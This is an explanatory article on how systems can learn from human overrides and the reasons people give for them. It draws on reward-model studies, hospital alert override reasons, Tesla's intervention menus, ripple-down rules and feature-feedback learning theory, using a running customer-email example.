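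Another feeding experiment tested what happens when the reward model lacks a feature that the preferences depend on. With every relevant feature available, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. When the researchers hid the food from the reward model, success fell to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Yet a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without any information about the food. This shows that the reward model couldn't learn the task from the labels, even though the remaining inputs were enough to do it.

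No people took part in these experiments, and for the main results a formula labelled every pair without error. Human labels would presumably be worse, which makes the failures more striking. When a simulated judge got about 3% of the comparisons wrong, performance dropped, and adding data seemed to lower it further. However, the reward models were small networks trained from scratch, and the researchers had looked for tasks that showed the problem. In a simpler task, which mainly rewards a simulated animal for running forwards, the mismatch between the learned and true rewards largely disappeared with more data.

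### Later attempts to remove the false features

Researchers have since looked for similar mistakes in the reward models used to train language models. The false feature in these models is often an answer's length or style. People may prefer longer answers because they contain more information, but a reward model that learns to favor length will also give high scores to padded answers.

One approach is to split what the reward model extracts from an answer into relevant and irrelevant parts. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proposes isolating the factors that reflect true preferences, then training the reward model on them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) likewise filters out information that has no causal effect on the reward, so a change in length alone should not change the score.

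These methods may well help when length and quality usually, but not always, go together. They are still subject to the condition that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out. If every informative answer in the data is also long, something other than the labels has to determine whether informativeness or length belongs in the part that matters. A designer can reasonably decide in advance that length shouldn't count, but it is hard to make that decision for 20 features of a customer account. Hwang and colleagues get the extra information from the people who make the comparisons, by training the reward model on their reasons as well as their choices.

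### A theory of learning from language

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, work out mathematically how much an explanation can speed up learning. In their setting, a system repeatedly chooses an action and receives feedback in words. Each action also earns a reward, which the system never sees. The aim is to keep regret low, meaning the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action.

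The system starts with a set of hypotheses, each a text that describes the problem fully enough to determine the reward for every action and the feedback that would follow it. In the customer example, one hypothesis might be "the reviewer rejects offers to anyone with an open complaint", and another might attribute the rejections to the old price plan.

For each hypothesis, a verifier then takes an action and the feedback on it and returns a penalty between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback. Xu and colleagues compare the verifier to a unit test, which can show that code is wrong but can't prove that it is right. They illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The system guesses heads and the feedback is "match", which rules out 0 but not 0.1 or 0.5. Fuller feedback, such as a remark that the coin seems to favour tails,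 could also count against 0.5.

The theory needs three assumptions. First, the true hypothesis must be in the set, and the system must be able to work out what reward each hypothesis implies. Second, the system must be able to interpret the feedback, which means having a verifier. Third, the feedback must be unbiased:

$$\eta \in \arg\min_{\eta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{O \sim f_\eta(a)}\left[\ell(a, O, \eta')\right]$$

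Here $\eta$ is the true hypothesis, $a$ is an action, $O$ is the feedback, $f_\eta(a)$ gives the probability of each possible piece of feedback on that action, and $\ell$ is the verifier's penalty. The formula requires that no other hypothesis have a lower average penalty than the true one. Individual pieces of feedback can be wrong, provided the errors don't consistently favour some other hypothesis. A reviewer who sometimes picks the wrong menu item by accident would probably satisfy this condition, but if she always picked the first item to save time, she would violate it, and her feedback could lead the system to discard the true hypothesis.

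Xu and colleagues also consider a verifier that makes small errors. If its average error is at most $\Delta$, the bound on regret gains a term that grows by order $\sqrt{\Delta}$ each round. Reducing the error to a quarter of its size therefore only halves this term, and more feedback doesn't remove it.

They define a problem's transfer eluder dimension to measure how hard the problem is. It is roughly the length of the longest series of actions in which each action could still reveal something new. An action could do so if two hypotheses that both fit the feedback on all the earlier actions still predict noticeably different rewards for it. When feedback is informative, few hypotheses remain after each round, so the series is short.

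The main example is a problem with $L$ steps, each with $S$ options, only one of which is correct. The table shows the order of the dimension for four kinds of feedback, with the figures for five steps and ten options per step.

| Feedback | Order of the dimension | With $S = 10$ and $L = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole answer is right | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
| The place of the first error | $S \times L$ | 50 |
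| The correction of the first error | $L$ | 5 |
| A full demonstration | 1 | 1 |

If the system learns only whether the whole answer is right, each wrong attempt rules out one of the 100,000 possible answers. If it also learns where the first error is, it can work out the steps one at a time, trying at most ten options for each. If someone corrects the first error, the system gains at least one correct step per attempt, and a full demonstration gives it all the correct steps at once.

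These figures are bounds on complexity, not measurements of how much feedback anyone saved. "Order" means that constant factors are ignored. The proof for the second row gives 51, and the same notation would apply to 5,000 if the extra factor of 100 stayed fixed as $S$ and $L$ grew. The regret bound for Xu and colleagues' algorithm depends on the square root of the dimension, so going from 100,000 to 50 would shrink the bound by a factor of about 45, not 2,000, if everything else in it stayed the same.

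The dimension can also overstate the difficulty. If feedback reveals the best action but nothing about the rewards of the others, the dimension can be infinite, even though the system only has to take that action. The researchers' experiments, on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, compared ways for a language model to use feedback, not kinds of feedback, so they don't show whether an explanation helps as much in practice as the table suggests.

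The table also covers a single problem with a fixed answer, whereas a company wants an override to improve decisions about other cases. For account C, the system only has to choose between sending the email and not sending it, so "don't send the email" is a full demonstration but contains no more information than a rejection. It also doesn't help with the next account. For that, the system needs to learn the reviewer's rule, and "open complaint" narrows down the possible rules far more than the correct answer for one customer does. Xu and colleagues note that their analysis extends to problems where the best action depends on the situation, but they don't work out a similar table for those problems.

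One of their results does support asking for a reason as well as a verdict. They prove that, by their measure, learning from language is no harder than learning from rewards if the feedback can distinguish any two hypotheses that imply different rewards. An explanation alone might not meet this condition. "This customer has been with us for years" could be an argument for or against a discount. If the explanation comes with a rejection, the system at least has the information in the rejection.

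### Choosing better comparisons

One objection is that the system could do without reasons if it chose better cases to show the reviewer. In the example with 20 features, it could choose each account to have about half of the remaining candidates, so that each decision eliminates about half of them. Five decisions would then be certain to identify the true feature, whereas even nine leave some doubt when accounts arrive at random. The system could also find out whether the reviewer acted on the complaint or the price plan by showing her a customer who is on the old plan and has no complaint. If no such customer exists, an engineer can invent one.

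Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend this sort of deliberate intervention because data from ordinary use of a system often lack the necessary combinations. Intervening can be quite easy with text. For example, a developer who suspects that length is distorting the scores can ask people to compare answers with the same content but different lengths.

The experimental support is modest. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds with misleading features. In three of them, the system carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the system moves and calms when it stops. In attempts where the system goes straight to the goal and stops there, the water is calm when it succeeds, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water anywhere.

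Their method picks the attempt whose ranking should be most informative for the reward model, then uses comparisons to place it in a ranking of all the attempts so far. With the same number of comparisons, it got a higher average return than ordinary preference learning in all six tasks. In a task with a strip of lava, the average was 17.7 rather than 8.7, mainly because fewer training runs ended with the system pursuing the wrong goal. However, there were only five runs per task, and the researchers describe the statistical evidence as "not particularly strong". Two older methods of choosing comparisons often did no better than the ordinary approach. The simulated judges made few mistakes, and the researchers' method may perform poorly when judges make more.

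Tien and colleagues tried something simpler. They repeatedly collected new attempts from the latest robot, labelled how these compared with each other and with the old ones, and trained the reward model and the robot further. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted the labels well, but the robot still performed poorly. New comparisons don't seem to help much unless they separate the features.

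So better comparisons can replace reasons when the data include the relevant feature, someone can find or construct cases where it occurs without the features that usually accompany it, and the judges are fairly reliable. A laboratory that pays people to compare answers can often meet these conditions. Overrides, however, come from whatever cases turn up at work. They can also be missing where they would be most useful. If the system wrongly learns that customers on the old plan should get no offers, it stops proposing them, and the reviewer has none to accept. The company would have to keep some of those proposals in the queue to discover the mistake.

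A reviewer could also answer hypothetical questions, such as whether she would still reject the email if the complaint were settled. Answering them takes her about as long as explaining why she rejected the email, and somebody has to guess the right question first.

For account A, no selection of recorded cases would be enough to show the reviewer's reason. The system might find two accounts with identical records where she accepted one email and rejected the other. She might know something that isn't in the records, or she might have clicked the wrong button, and somebody would have to ask her which it was.

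## How reasons are collected

The form of the question limits what the reviewer can answer when asked why she rejected an email. A menu may not include her reason, and she may skip a text box when she is busy. The table compares five ways of answering, including the reason code, a stated reason chosen from a fixed list.

| Form | What the reviewer does | Cost to her | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
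| Reason code | Picks "customer temporarily closed" from a menu | A click or two, plus reading the menu | Her reason isn't on the menu, or she picks whatever is quickest |
| Free text | Types "shut for company holiday until the 14th" | Some typing | She leaves it blank, or nobody reads what she wrote |
| Marked feature or passage | Clicks on a figure or highlights words in the draft | A click, once she has found the place | The mark shows where the problem is but not what it is |
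| Spoken note | Says aloud what she would have typed | A few seconds of talking | She leaves out details, or the software mishears her |
| Proposed reason | Confirms or corrects the system's guess | One click if the guess is right | She accepts a plausible guess that is wrong |

It is hard to say more exactly how much time and effort people spend giving reasons. Microsoft's *Build active learning from human feedback*, a training page for developers, gives three seconds as the time needed to choose a rejection category. The company in its example is fictional, so the figure is a design assumption and not a measurement.

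### Menus in hospitals

Much of the evidence on reason codes comes from hospitals. Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as drug interactions, and often asks for a reason if they go ahead anyway.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where staff could choose from eleven reasons. They chose none for 37.7% of the overrides. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which records that a doctor agreed but not why. About four in five overrides therefore had no usable reason. Staff typed something for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

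A menu can also offer the wrong kind of options. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, which doctors overrode 742 times. Apart from "other", every override reason on the menu was something the doctor planned to do next. In 650 cases, doctors chose options to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These answers are somewhat useful because they suggest that the alert might wait for a second reading. But doctors also typed 98 comments, which included reasons missing from the menu, such as that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug or that a colleague should decide.

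Adding "other" to the menu helps only if people explain why they chose it. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts in primary care, prescribers chose "other" 98 times but typed an explanation only 18 times. The most common code, at 44%, was a promise to monitor the patient as recommended. The researchers judged nearly a third of all the overrides inappropriate, mostly because the drugs put patients at greater risk. They were judging the prescriptions, so an override could be inappropriate even if the prescriber's reason was honest.

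Fewer studies check whether the codes are true. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports a partial check of 3,959 explanations for prescribing two drugs that both lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat that becomes dangerous if it lasts too long. In 146 cases (3.7%), the check led to a recommendation to the doctor, because the interval was too long or because nobody had documented it while the patient was on both drugs. Most of the explanations gave no cause for action, but this does not show that they were true.

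*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found that many of the reasons described the alert as inaccurate. Across the ten sites in that study, "not clinically significant" was the second most common reason, according to *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*. From such an answer, a hospital can tell that the alert needs review, but not what is wrong with it. Other reasons referred the matter to a colleague, who often couldn't see them.

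The software company could avoid some of these problems by listing causes instead of plans, and by reading the "other" answers regularly to find missing options. "Office closed" and "open complaint" would be useful options. "Reviewed by account manager" would probably be a popular choice, but an engineer would learn almost nothing from it.

### Comments that exposed faulty alerts

Free text worked much better at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston. Its doctors could type a comment when they overrode an alert, but the hospitals kept these comments for audits and did not normally use them to fix the alerts. A student researcher reviewing overrides noticed that some doctors had written furious comments. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then checked whether these doctors' complaints were justified.

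Over nearly two years, 282 alert rules fired at least once, and 120 of them received ten or more comments, 36,369 in all. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each of the 120 rules and compared them with patients' records and the logic of the rule. The researchers classified 62 rules as broken, meaning that the alert had fired at least once when it shouldn't have under the rule's stated logic. Another 13 worked as designed but didn't account for an important fact in the patient's chart. The remaining 45 seemed fine.

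Those 75 faulty rules make up 27% of all the rules in use. The true share could be higher, because the researchers didn't investigate rules with few comments. But one misfire was enough to count a rule as broken, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of the alerts doctors saw were wrong.

Three of the cases show how far a comment can take an engineer:

- One alert was meant to warn doctors when a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. A doctor complained that the patient's level was 4.3, well above the limit of 3.0. The rule turned out to misfire when the potassium field contained a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which means that the blood sample was damaged. After the repair, the alert fired 474 times a week instead of 977.
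- Another alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients who were already taking one. "On carvedilol!!!!!!!", wrote one doctor. The drug database listed carvedilol as an "alpha/beta blocker", a class that the rule had left out.
- A third alert called for blood tests in patients on cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops and didn't need the tests. The hospital added an exception for eye drops, but the alert fired about as often as before.

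The carvedilol comment almost described the fix. The potassium comment showed only that the alert was wrong, so someone with access to the rule and the records had to find out why. A reviewer at the software company would often be able to tell only that the system was wrong. She can see that account E's logins did not fall by more than half, but she may not know which line of code or step in the system's reasoning caused the error.

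Aaron and colleagues also tested three ways of finding the faulty rules without reading every comment. Choosing 20 of the 120 rules at random would turn up about 12 with a fault. The 20 rules with the most comments per alert included only eight. The 20 with the largest share of angry comments, identified from a list of words and punctuation, included 16. A statistical classifier trained on hand-labelled comments found 17, but labelling the comments was a lot of work for one more rule. The hospital group dropped the classifier because comments averaged 25 characters and staff could read all of them every day. It now emails each day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts, with the angry ones highlighted.

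The Boston and Saudi results can be reconciled. A faulty rule repeats the same mistake, so one good comment among 50 can expose it even if the other 49 are blank or abusive. But an engineer who wants to know why people reject particular decisions, or how often each reason occurs, needs usable answers from a much larger share of overrides.

### Asking drivers why they took over

Tesla has tried both spoken notes and a menu to collect drivers' reasons for overrides. Its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and overrides it by taking over when necessary.

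An early version of Tesla's driving software had a button that flagged the moment something went wrong. Tesla then introduced optional voice notes in which drivers could describe the reason, according to Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11*. A spoken note can include details that a button can't record, such as "it was in the wrong lane for the school entrance", and the driver doesn't have to type.

In April 2026 Tesla added a menu for drivers to report why they had taken over from its driving software. In the release notes, which the Tesla data service Tessie reproduces in *Version 2026.2.9.8* (2026), Tesla asked drivers to help improve the software by "selecting an intervention reason on the main screen after taking over", but didn't explain how it would use the answers. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* (2026), the menu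 soon began to stay on the screen until the driver chose a category or recorded a note.

The first menu offered "preference", "comfort", "critical" and "other". Within days Tesla replaced "other" with "navigation", because drivers had no good way to report a bad route. By June the options were "navigation", "parking", "critical" and "other", according to Infobae's *Tesla te obliga a hablar* (2026). A month-by-month count of reasons would therefore partly reflect changes to the menu, since a driver who took over in early May to park could not have chosen "parking".

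Drivers soon found ways to avoid the question. Some tapped an option at random, Electrek reported, and others pressed the microphone button twice to send an empty note. Tesla then required voice notes to last at least three seconds, which made choosing from the menu quicker. Many owners chose "critical", the category for serious incidents, because the menu annoyed them, according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026). Honest drivers could also give misleading answers. Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026) gives an example from its writer's own driving. He sometimes took over to back into a parking space so that he could charge the car. He had no complaint about the software, but the menu had no option for that, so he chose "preference".

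These reports come from drivers and specialist news sites. They show that Tesla collected false answers, but not how many.

The data may still have been useful. Infobae reported that Elon Musk had announced that parking was the main reason for takeovers, and that the software would learn to copy drivers' parking habits in places they often visit, such as home or work. A rough count is probably good enough for choosing which feature to build next, but it would be much less reliable for teaching the car what it should have done at a particular junction, where one takeover wrongly marked "critical" could matter.

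Tesla removed the menu from version 15 in November 2026. Teslarati could not tell whether Tesla did this because of the complaints or because it no longer needed the answers.

The question also came at a bad time, just after a takeover, when the driver most needed to watch the road. Tesla could instead have listed the takeovers and their locations at the end of the trip and let the driver explain any that mattered. Drivers would have forgotten some details by then, but they would not have had to answer while driving.

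### Marked passages and proposed reasons

Marking works best when the problem is visible on the screen. For account D, the reviewer can highlight the exclamation marks and the joke about Mondays that made the draft too chirpy. For account E, she can click the 60% that the system wrongly treated as the size of the fall. Either mark saves an engineer from searching the whole output.

A mark can still be ambiguous. If she highlights "20% discount", she may think the discount is too large, the company no longer offers it, or this customer should get no discount. Account A is harder because the holiday isn't on the screen. The nearest thing she could mark is the login figure, which is correct.

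The system can also suggest a reason for the reviewer to confirm. Once the company has connected its complaints database, for example, the system could suggest that she rejected account C's email because of the open complaint, and she could confirm with one click. But she might accept a suggestion that sounds sensible even if she rejected the email for another reason. People can also be mistaken about their own reasons, however the company asks for them.

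A safer design lets her answer first. Suppose she types "shut until the 14th, Maria told me on the phone". A language model could turn this into "Office closed until 14 August; applies to account A only" for her to confirm. She would then be checking the model's interpretation of her reason instead of a reason it suggested. She might still confirm everything without reading it, so the company should track how often she makes corrections. If she never makes any, either the model is very accurate or she has stopped reading its versions.

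### A record for account A

A reason is more useful when the company stores it with the details of the decision. In the example record below, account A's office closed on Monday 3 August and the reviewer rejected the email a week later.

| Field | Entry for account A | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Weekly logins fell from 60 to 2 in the week ending 7 August; no closure on file | Run a changed system on the same inputs |
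| Proposed decision | Email a 20% discount, under version 3 of the login rule | Find the rule, prompt or model responsible |
| Correction | Send nothing | Give a test its right answer, or a reward model its preferred option |
| Reason | Missing fact: office closed for company holiday | Choose the kind of repair |
| Evidence | Maria, the customer's contact, told the reviewer by phone on 31 July | Check the reason if somebody disputes it |
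| Scope | Account A, low-login warnings only | Keep the repair away from other accounts |
| End date | Office reopens on 17 August | Stop the repair from hiding a real decline |
| Author | The reviewer's name and role, with the time of the rejection | Ask her a follow-up question, or check whether she can speak for the company |

The reviewer can write one sentence instead of filling in eight boxes. The software already has a record of the situation, the proposal, what she did instead and who she is. Her sentence about Maria supplies the reason, the evidence and the end date. The scope can start as "this account only", and she can widen it.

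The situation field should hold a copy of the inputs as they were when she rejected the email. If it holds only the account's name, an engineer who tests a new version in October will test it on October's logins. The tool described in Databricks' *Collect feedback and build datasets* stores the right answer alongside the original inputs and outputs, and keeps feedback on what the system did separate from a statement of what it should have done.

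Microsoft's sample code can confuse the reason for a rejection with the correct action. It turns each rejection into a test case, and if nobody has entered the correct action, it uses the reviewer's comment instead. A comment such as "office closed for holiday" would then become the action the system would have to take to pass the test.

The same code is supposed to keep only rejections with a clear reason, but it accepts any rejection whose category isn't "other", including one with no category and no comment. If the category is "other", the comment must be longer than 20 characters, so the code would throw out "On carvedilol". The Saudi hospitals' staff often left the reason blank, so a company that copied this code could end up testing its system against many empty answers.

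*AI Decision Review Guidelines* sets out a more detailed form for analysts who check an AI system's handling of security alerts. Analysts record the corrected outcome, the reason, any context the system missed, their confidence in the correction, and a suggested improvement. In one example, the missing context was that a suspicious internet address belonged to a known business partner. The form has no field for scope or an end date, so if the partnership ended, nothing in the record would prompt anyone to remove an exception made for that address.

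A company needs fewer fields for audits. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the rationale and the time of each decision. That would show who rejected account A's email and why, but an engineer would need the other fields to prevent a repeat.

### When to ask

Asking for a reason every time can change how often people override. Goodwin (2000) tested this in an experiment on sales-type forecasting problems, where foreseeable special events disturb a regular pattern. Goodwin tried three remedies for two problems found in earlier research: forecasters made needless adjustments, and they ignored statistical forecasts that would have been a good starting point.

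1. The statistical forecast stood unless the forecaster explicitly asked to change it.
2. The forecaster had to record a reason for any change.
3. The forecaster entered the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast.

The first two led people to make better use of the statistical forecasts and improved accuracy. The third was less successful. Since an explicit request helped even without a reason, asking for reasons may help partly because the extra effort gives people a moment to decide that a change isn't worth making.

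The same requirement produced poor answers in Saudi hospitals and Teslas, perhaps because people there had less choice about overriding. A forecaster can avoid the question by leaving the forecast alone, which is often the right thing to do. A doctor whose patient needs the drug, or a driver heading for a kerb, will override anyway and then give whatever answer is quickest. Mandatory reasons therefore seem best suited to overrides that are often unnecessary, though even there they may deter some good ones. For example, a tired reviewer might let account B's email go out because explaining about the school holidays is too much trouble.

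Asking about a random sample of overrides takes less time than asking about all of them. If the company has 500 overrides a month and each answer takes 15 seconds, asking every time takes about two hours a month, while asking about one in ten takes about 12 minutes. But a sample can miss uncommon reasons. If ten of the 500 overrides share a reason, a one-in-ten sample has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of missing all ten. If 30 share a reason, the chance of missing them all is about 4%.

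The company can also ask only when the answer would change what it does next. Suppose the system has a best guess at the reason, and $p$ is the probability that the guess is right. If acting on a wrong guess would spoil $n$ later decisions at a cost of $c$ each, and asking costs $k$, then asking is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,n\,c > k$$

Suppose a reviewer rejects an email, and the system estimates a 90% chance that she objected to the open complaint rather than the old price plan. If a wrong guess would make her reject 50 more emails at ten seconds each, the expected waste is 50 seconds, so a 15-second question is worth asking. If it would affect only five emails, the expected waste is five seconds and the system should not ask. It also should not ask if both explanations call for the same change. This calculation assumes that her answer would settle which explanation is right.

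This rule can fail because $p$ depends on which explanations the system includes. For account A, it might calculate a 95% probability that the price plan was to blame, because it has no information about the holiday. Microsoft suggests giving priority to rejections where the system was confident in its proposal. This would help catch such cases because it doesn't require a list of possible reasons. A small random sample would also help, since it doesn't depend on the system's confidence.

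Some of the sample should come from decisions that nobody overrode. *AI Decision Review Guidelines* recommends daily checks on a few of the alerts that the AI system closed by itself, because a mistaken closure may otherwise go unnoticed. Similarly, the software company could show the reviewer a few customers whom the system decided not to email. One of them might have told her on the phone that he is leaving, even though his logins have barely fallen.

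## Turning a reason into a rule, an exception or a new input

### Adding a missing input

The record of account A's rejection includes the closure dates, but the system has nowhere to look them up. The simplest fix is a closure calendar, a table that lists the first and last day of each account's closures and who supplied the dates. An engineer then changes the login rule so that it proposes a discount email only if logins fell by more than half and the calendar shows no closure that week. The reviewer's rejection supplies the first row, 3 to 16 August, and the system proposes no discount email for account A until the office reopens on the 17th.

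The engineer also has to make the rule compare each week with the most recent earlier week when the office was open. Suppose account A has 20 logins in its first week back. That looks like a recovery compared with the last week of the holiday, but it is a fall of two-thirds from the 60 logins before the holiday, and the system should flag it.

Account managers are the natural choice to maintain the calendar's dates, because customers tell them about closures, while an engineer maintains the table and its connection to the rule. The company can add each closure when an override or a phone call reveals it, rather than collecting thousands of dates in advance, but the reviewer will then still have to reject the first email for most closures. She also has to keep checking, because an office with no closure listed may still be closed.

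People can also spot a missing input by reading a system's rules before anything goes wrong. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, medical experts reviewed seven rules that a program had learned from patient data. They found all but one reasonable and useful, though some seemed slightly too general. For the rules involving pain and fever, they raised the possibility of collecting more data.

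### Ripple-down rules

Account B needs an exception for schools in summer. With ripple-down rules, the reviewer can add it herself, without an engineer.

The method grew out of difficulty maintaining the rules of GARVAN-ES1, one of the first medical expert systems in routine use. The system, at a Sydney research institute, added comments to laboratory reports for family doctors. Compton and Jansen concluded that experts "never report on how they reach a decision" and instead justify why it is correct. They thought these justifications were accurate in context but caused problems when someone applied them outside it. For example, "It's a school" is a good reason to treat account B differently from an ordinary business, but a poor general rule for when to send discounts.

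Compton and Jansen's remedy was to store each justification with the case that prompted it. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, describes the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. The system applies its rules to a case and reaches a conclusion. Each rule has a stored case, the one that led someone to write it.
2. An expert rejects the conclusion and enters the right one.
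3. The system finds the rule responsible and sets its stored case beside the new case.
4. The expert picks a feature that separates the two.
5. The system adds an exception under the old rule, with that feature as its condition, and stores the new case with it. The old rule stays as it was.

Suppose someone wrote the login rule for account F, a law firm whose logins collapsed one March. When the reviewer rejects the email to account B, the system shows her the two accounts together. She picks two differences: account B is a school, and the month is July. She widens the second to "July or August", and the system adds rule 2 below. Once the company has its calendar, she can handle account A the same way, which produces rule 3.

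```
Rule 0: always -> no email
  except Rule 1: logins fell by more than half -> discount email    (account F)
    except Rule 2: school, in July or August -> no email            (account B)
    except Rule 3: calendar shows a closure this week -> no email   (account A)
```

The order matters for account A. Without the calendar, the system could still list differences between accounts A and F, such as country and price plan. If account A is in Italy and account F isn't, "customer is in Italy" would separate them, but an exception based on it would hide every Italian customer. So the reviewer needs a way to say that her reason isn't on the list.

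Because the new condition is false for account F, the exception can't change the decision about that account. Other old decisions are protected in this way only if they also have a stored case. If the company once rightly sent an email to a school in July and nobody wrote a rule about it, rule 2 would now reverse that decision. The company should therefore also test a new rule on old cases.

Exceptions can have exceptions. Suppose account G, another school, exports all its records in July, which suggests it is leaving. The reviewer could add a rule under rule 2 to send the email after all. An ordinary program can apply such a chain reliably, but a language model might not. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested frontier models on 225 scenarios, some from UK immigration requirements and others from invented rules for spacecraft and construction insurance. The models got all 43 English-language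 eligibility scenarios right, but made systematic errors on scenarios that combined several conditions with two or more levels of "unless". The exact accuracy figures will date quickly, but there is still little reason to have a language model apply rules that a few lines of code can apply.

A language model can be more useful for writing the rules. *RuleChef* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns examples, corrections and free-text comments into executable rules that people can review and edit. The model takes no part in later decisions. The reviewer could type "it's a school, they're always quiet in summer" and check the rule the model wrote.

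One override may also need more than one exception. Later versions of ripple-down rules allow several conclusions for each case, so several rules can fire at once. If the company has a second rule that proposes a discount when nobody opens the monthly usage report, the exception for schools under the login rule won't stop the second rule from proposing a discount to a school. Richards reports that commercial versions let the expert write the first exception and copy it to any other rule that would make the same mistake.

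### What happened in pathology

PEIRS, the first system of this kind in routine use, wrote comments on laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a trainee pathologist built about 2,000 rules, all but about 200 of them after the system went live. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day. PEIRS commented on about 100 of them, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when a new information system couldn't exchange cases with it.

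Some of the people behind PEIRS went on to found Pacific Knowledge Systems. The same account, drawing on the company's documents, gives these figures for its software:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Sites | More than 90 |
| Sets of rules in use | More than 800 |
| Patient reports a year | More than 28 million |
| Patient-specific reports issued without a human check | More than 80% |
| Largest set of rules | About 16,000 |
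| Median time for a pathologist to add a rule | A minute or two |

Pathologists built up one set to 3,000 rules over eight years, spending about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), an analysis of the company's logs, likewise found that experts kept adding rules for years, and that adding them stayed quick even as the set grew larger and older.

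Compton has a small shareholding in the company, and these figures measure use and effort rather than accuracy. They are still good evidence that experts will keep turning their corrections into rules for years if each rule takes a minute and they can see the result. A pathologist has usually noticed the important feature before deciding to add a rule, so selecting it takes little extra work.

Some evidence suggests that such rules also work well beyond the data they were built on. IBM researchers compared ripple-down rules with a commercial tool and two statistical methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All four did about equally well on addresses from the area that supplied the training data. On addresses from all over India, the ripple-down rules did much better, presumably because people had built their knowledge of addresses into them. Some of the errors could be fixed with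 only a new dictionary entry, just as the next customer to close for a holiday will need only a new row in the calendar.

A company can use ripple-down rules without replacing its existing system. *Paul Compton's home page* describes using them as a wrapper around that system. The existing system, which may be a machine-learning model, supplies the default decision, and a rule overrides it where an expert has found an error.

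### Learning from distinguishing features

In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) work out how many corrections a very similar procedure needs before it stops making mistakes. They start with a program that classifies animals.

Each time the program classifies an animal, it also names a similar animal it has seen before. It might classify a seahorse as a mammal because the seahorse resembles a horse. If the answer is wrong, a teacher gives the correct class and a feature that separates the two animals, in this case "lives in water". The feature only has to separate the seahorse's group from the horse's group, not all fish from all mammals. "Lives in water" wouldn't separate all fish from all mammals, because whales live in water too.

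The algorithm keeps a list of rules, each with an example, a label and some conditions. It also has a default answer, taken from the first case it sees. After a mistake, it does one of two things:

- If the default answer was wrong, it adds a new rule for the new case, with the teacher's feature as the condition.
- If a rule gave the wrong answer, it narrows that rule by adding the opposite of the teacher's feature.

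Suppose account F comes first, and "send the email" becomes the default. When account B arrives, the program proposes an email and cites account F. The reviewer rejects it with the reason "school in summer", and the program adds a rule to send nothing to schools in summer. Account G then matches that rule. If the reviewer says that account G should get an email because it has exported its records, the program narrows the rule to schools in summer that have not exported their records. With ripple-down rules, the reviewer would have left the rule unchanged and added an exception under it.

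Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the cases fall into $m$ groups, that all cases in a group have the same right answer, and that for any two groups with different answers, there is a single feature that separates them. The feature can be a combination, such as "school in summer". Under these assumptions, the algorithm makes at most $m^2$ mistakes.

Each mistake adds one condition to the list, so we can bound the number of mistakes by counting conditions. The list never has more than one rule per group, so it has at most $m$ rules. Each rule starts with one condition and gains another only when it wrongly covers a case from another group. The new condition permanently excludes that whole group, so a rule can gain at most $m-1$ conditions. The list therefore has at most $m$ rules with at most $m$ conditions each, which means at most $m^2$ mistakes.

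If the company's accounts fall into ten groups, the limit is 100 mistakes. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the algorithm makes at least $(m-1)(m-2)/2$ mistakes, or 36 for ten groups. If the reviewer uses only $k$ different features, the limit falls to $km$, or 40 with four features.

None of these formulas includes the number of recorded features. The limit is the same whether an account has 20 or 20,000 of them, because the reviewer names the relevant ones.

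Dasgupta and colleagues ran the algorithm on a standard dataset of 101 animals with seven classes and 21 features. In the run they report, it made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. A program played the teacher and picked at random among the features that separated the two animals, so the test illustrates the algorithm but doesn't show how well people would teach it.

The limit is proven only for a very good teacher. If the reviewer explains account B's rejection with "it's July", her reason separates account B from account F, whose logins fell in March. But ordinary businesses also lose interest in July, so the reason doesn't separate the two groups, and the proof no longer applies. Dasgupta and Sabato later showed in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) that a program can still learn from an imperfect teacher, with a limit that again doesn't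 depend on the number of features.

The teacher also has to correct every mistake, but at the software company she can't, because she sees only the emails the system proposes and not the ones it withholds. Once the program has its rule about schools, she won't hear about account G unless the company also shows her some accounts the system left alone.

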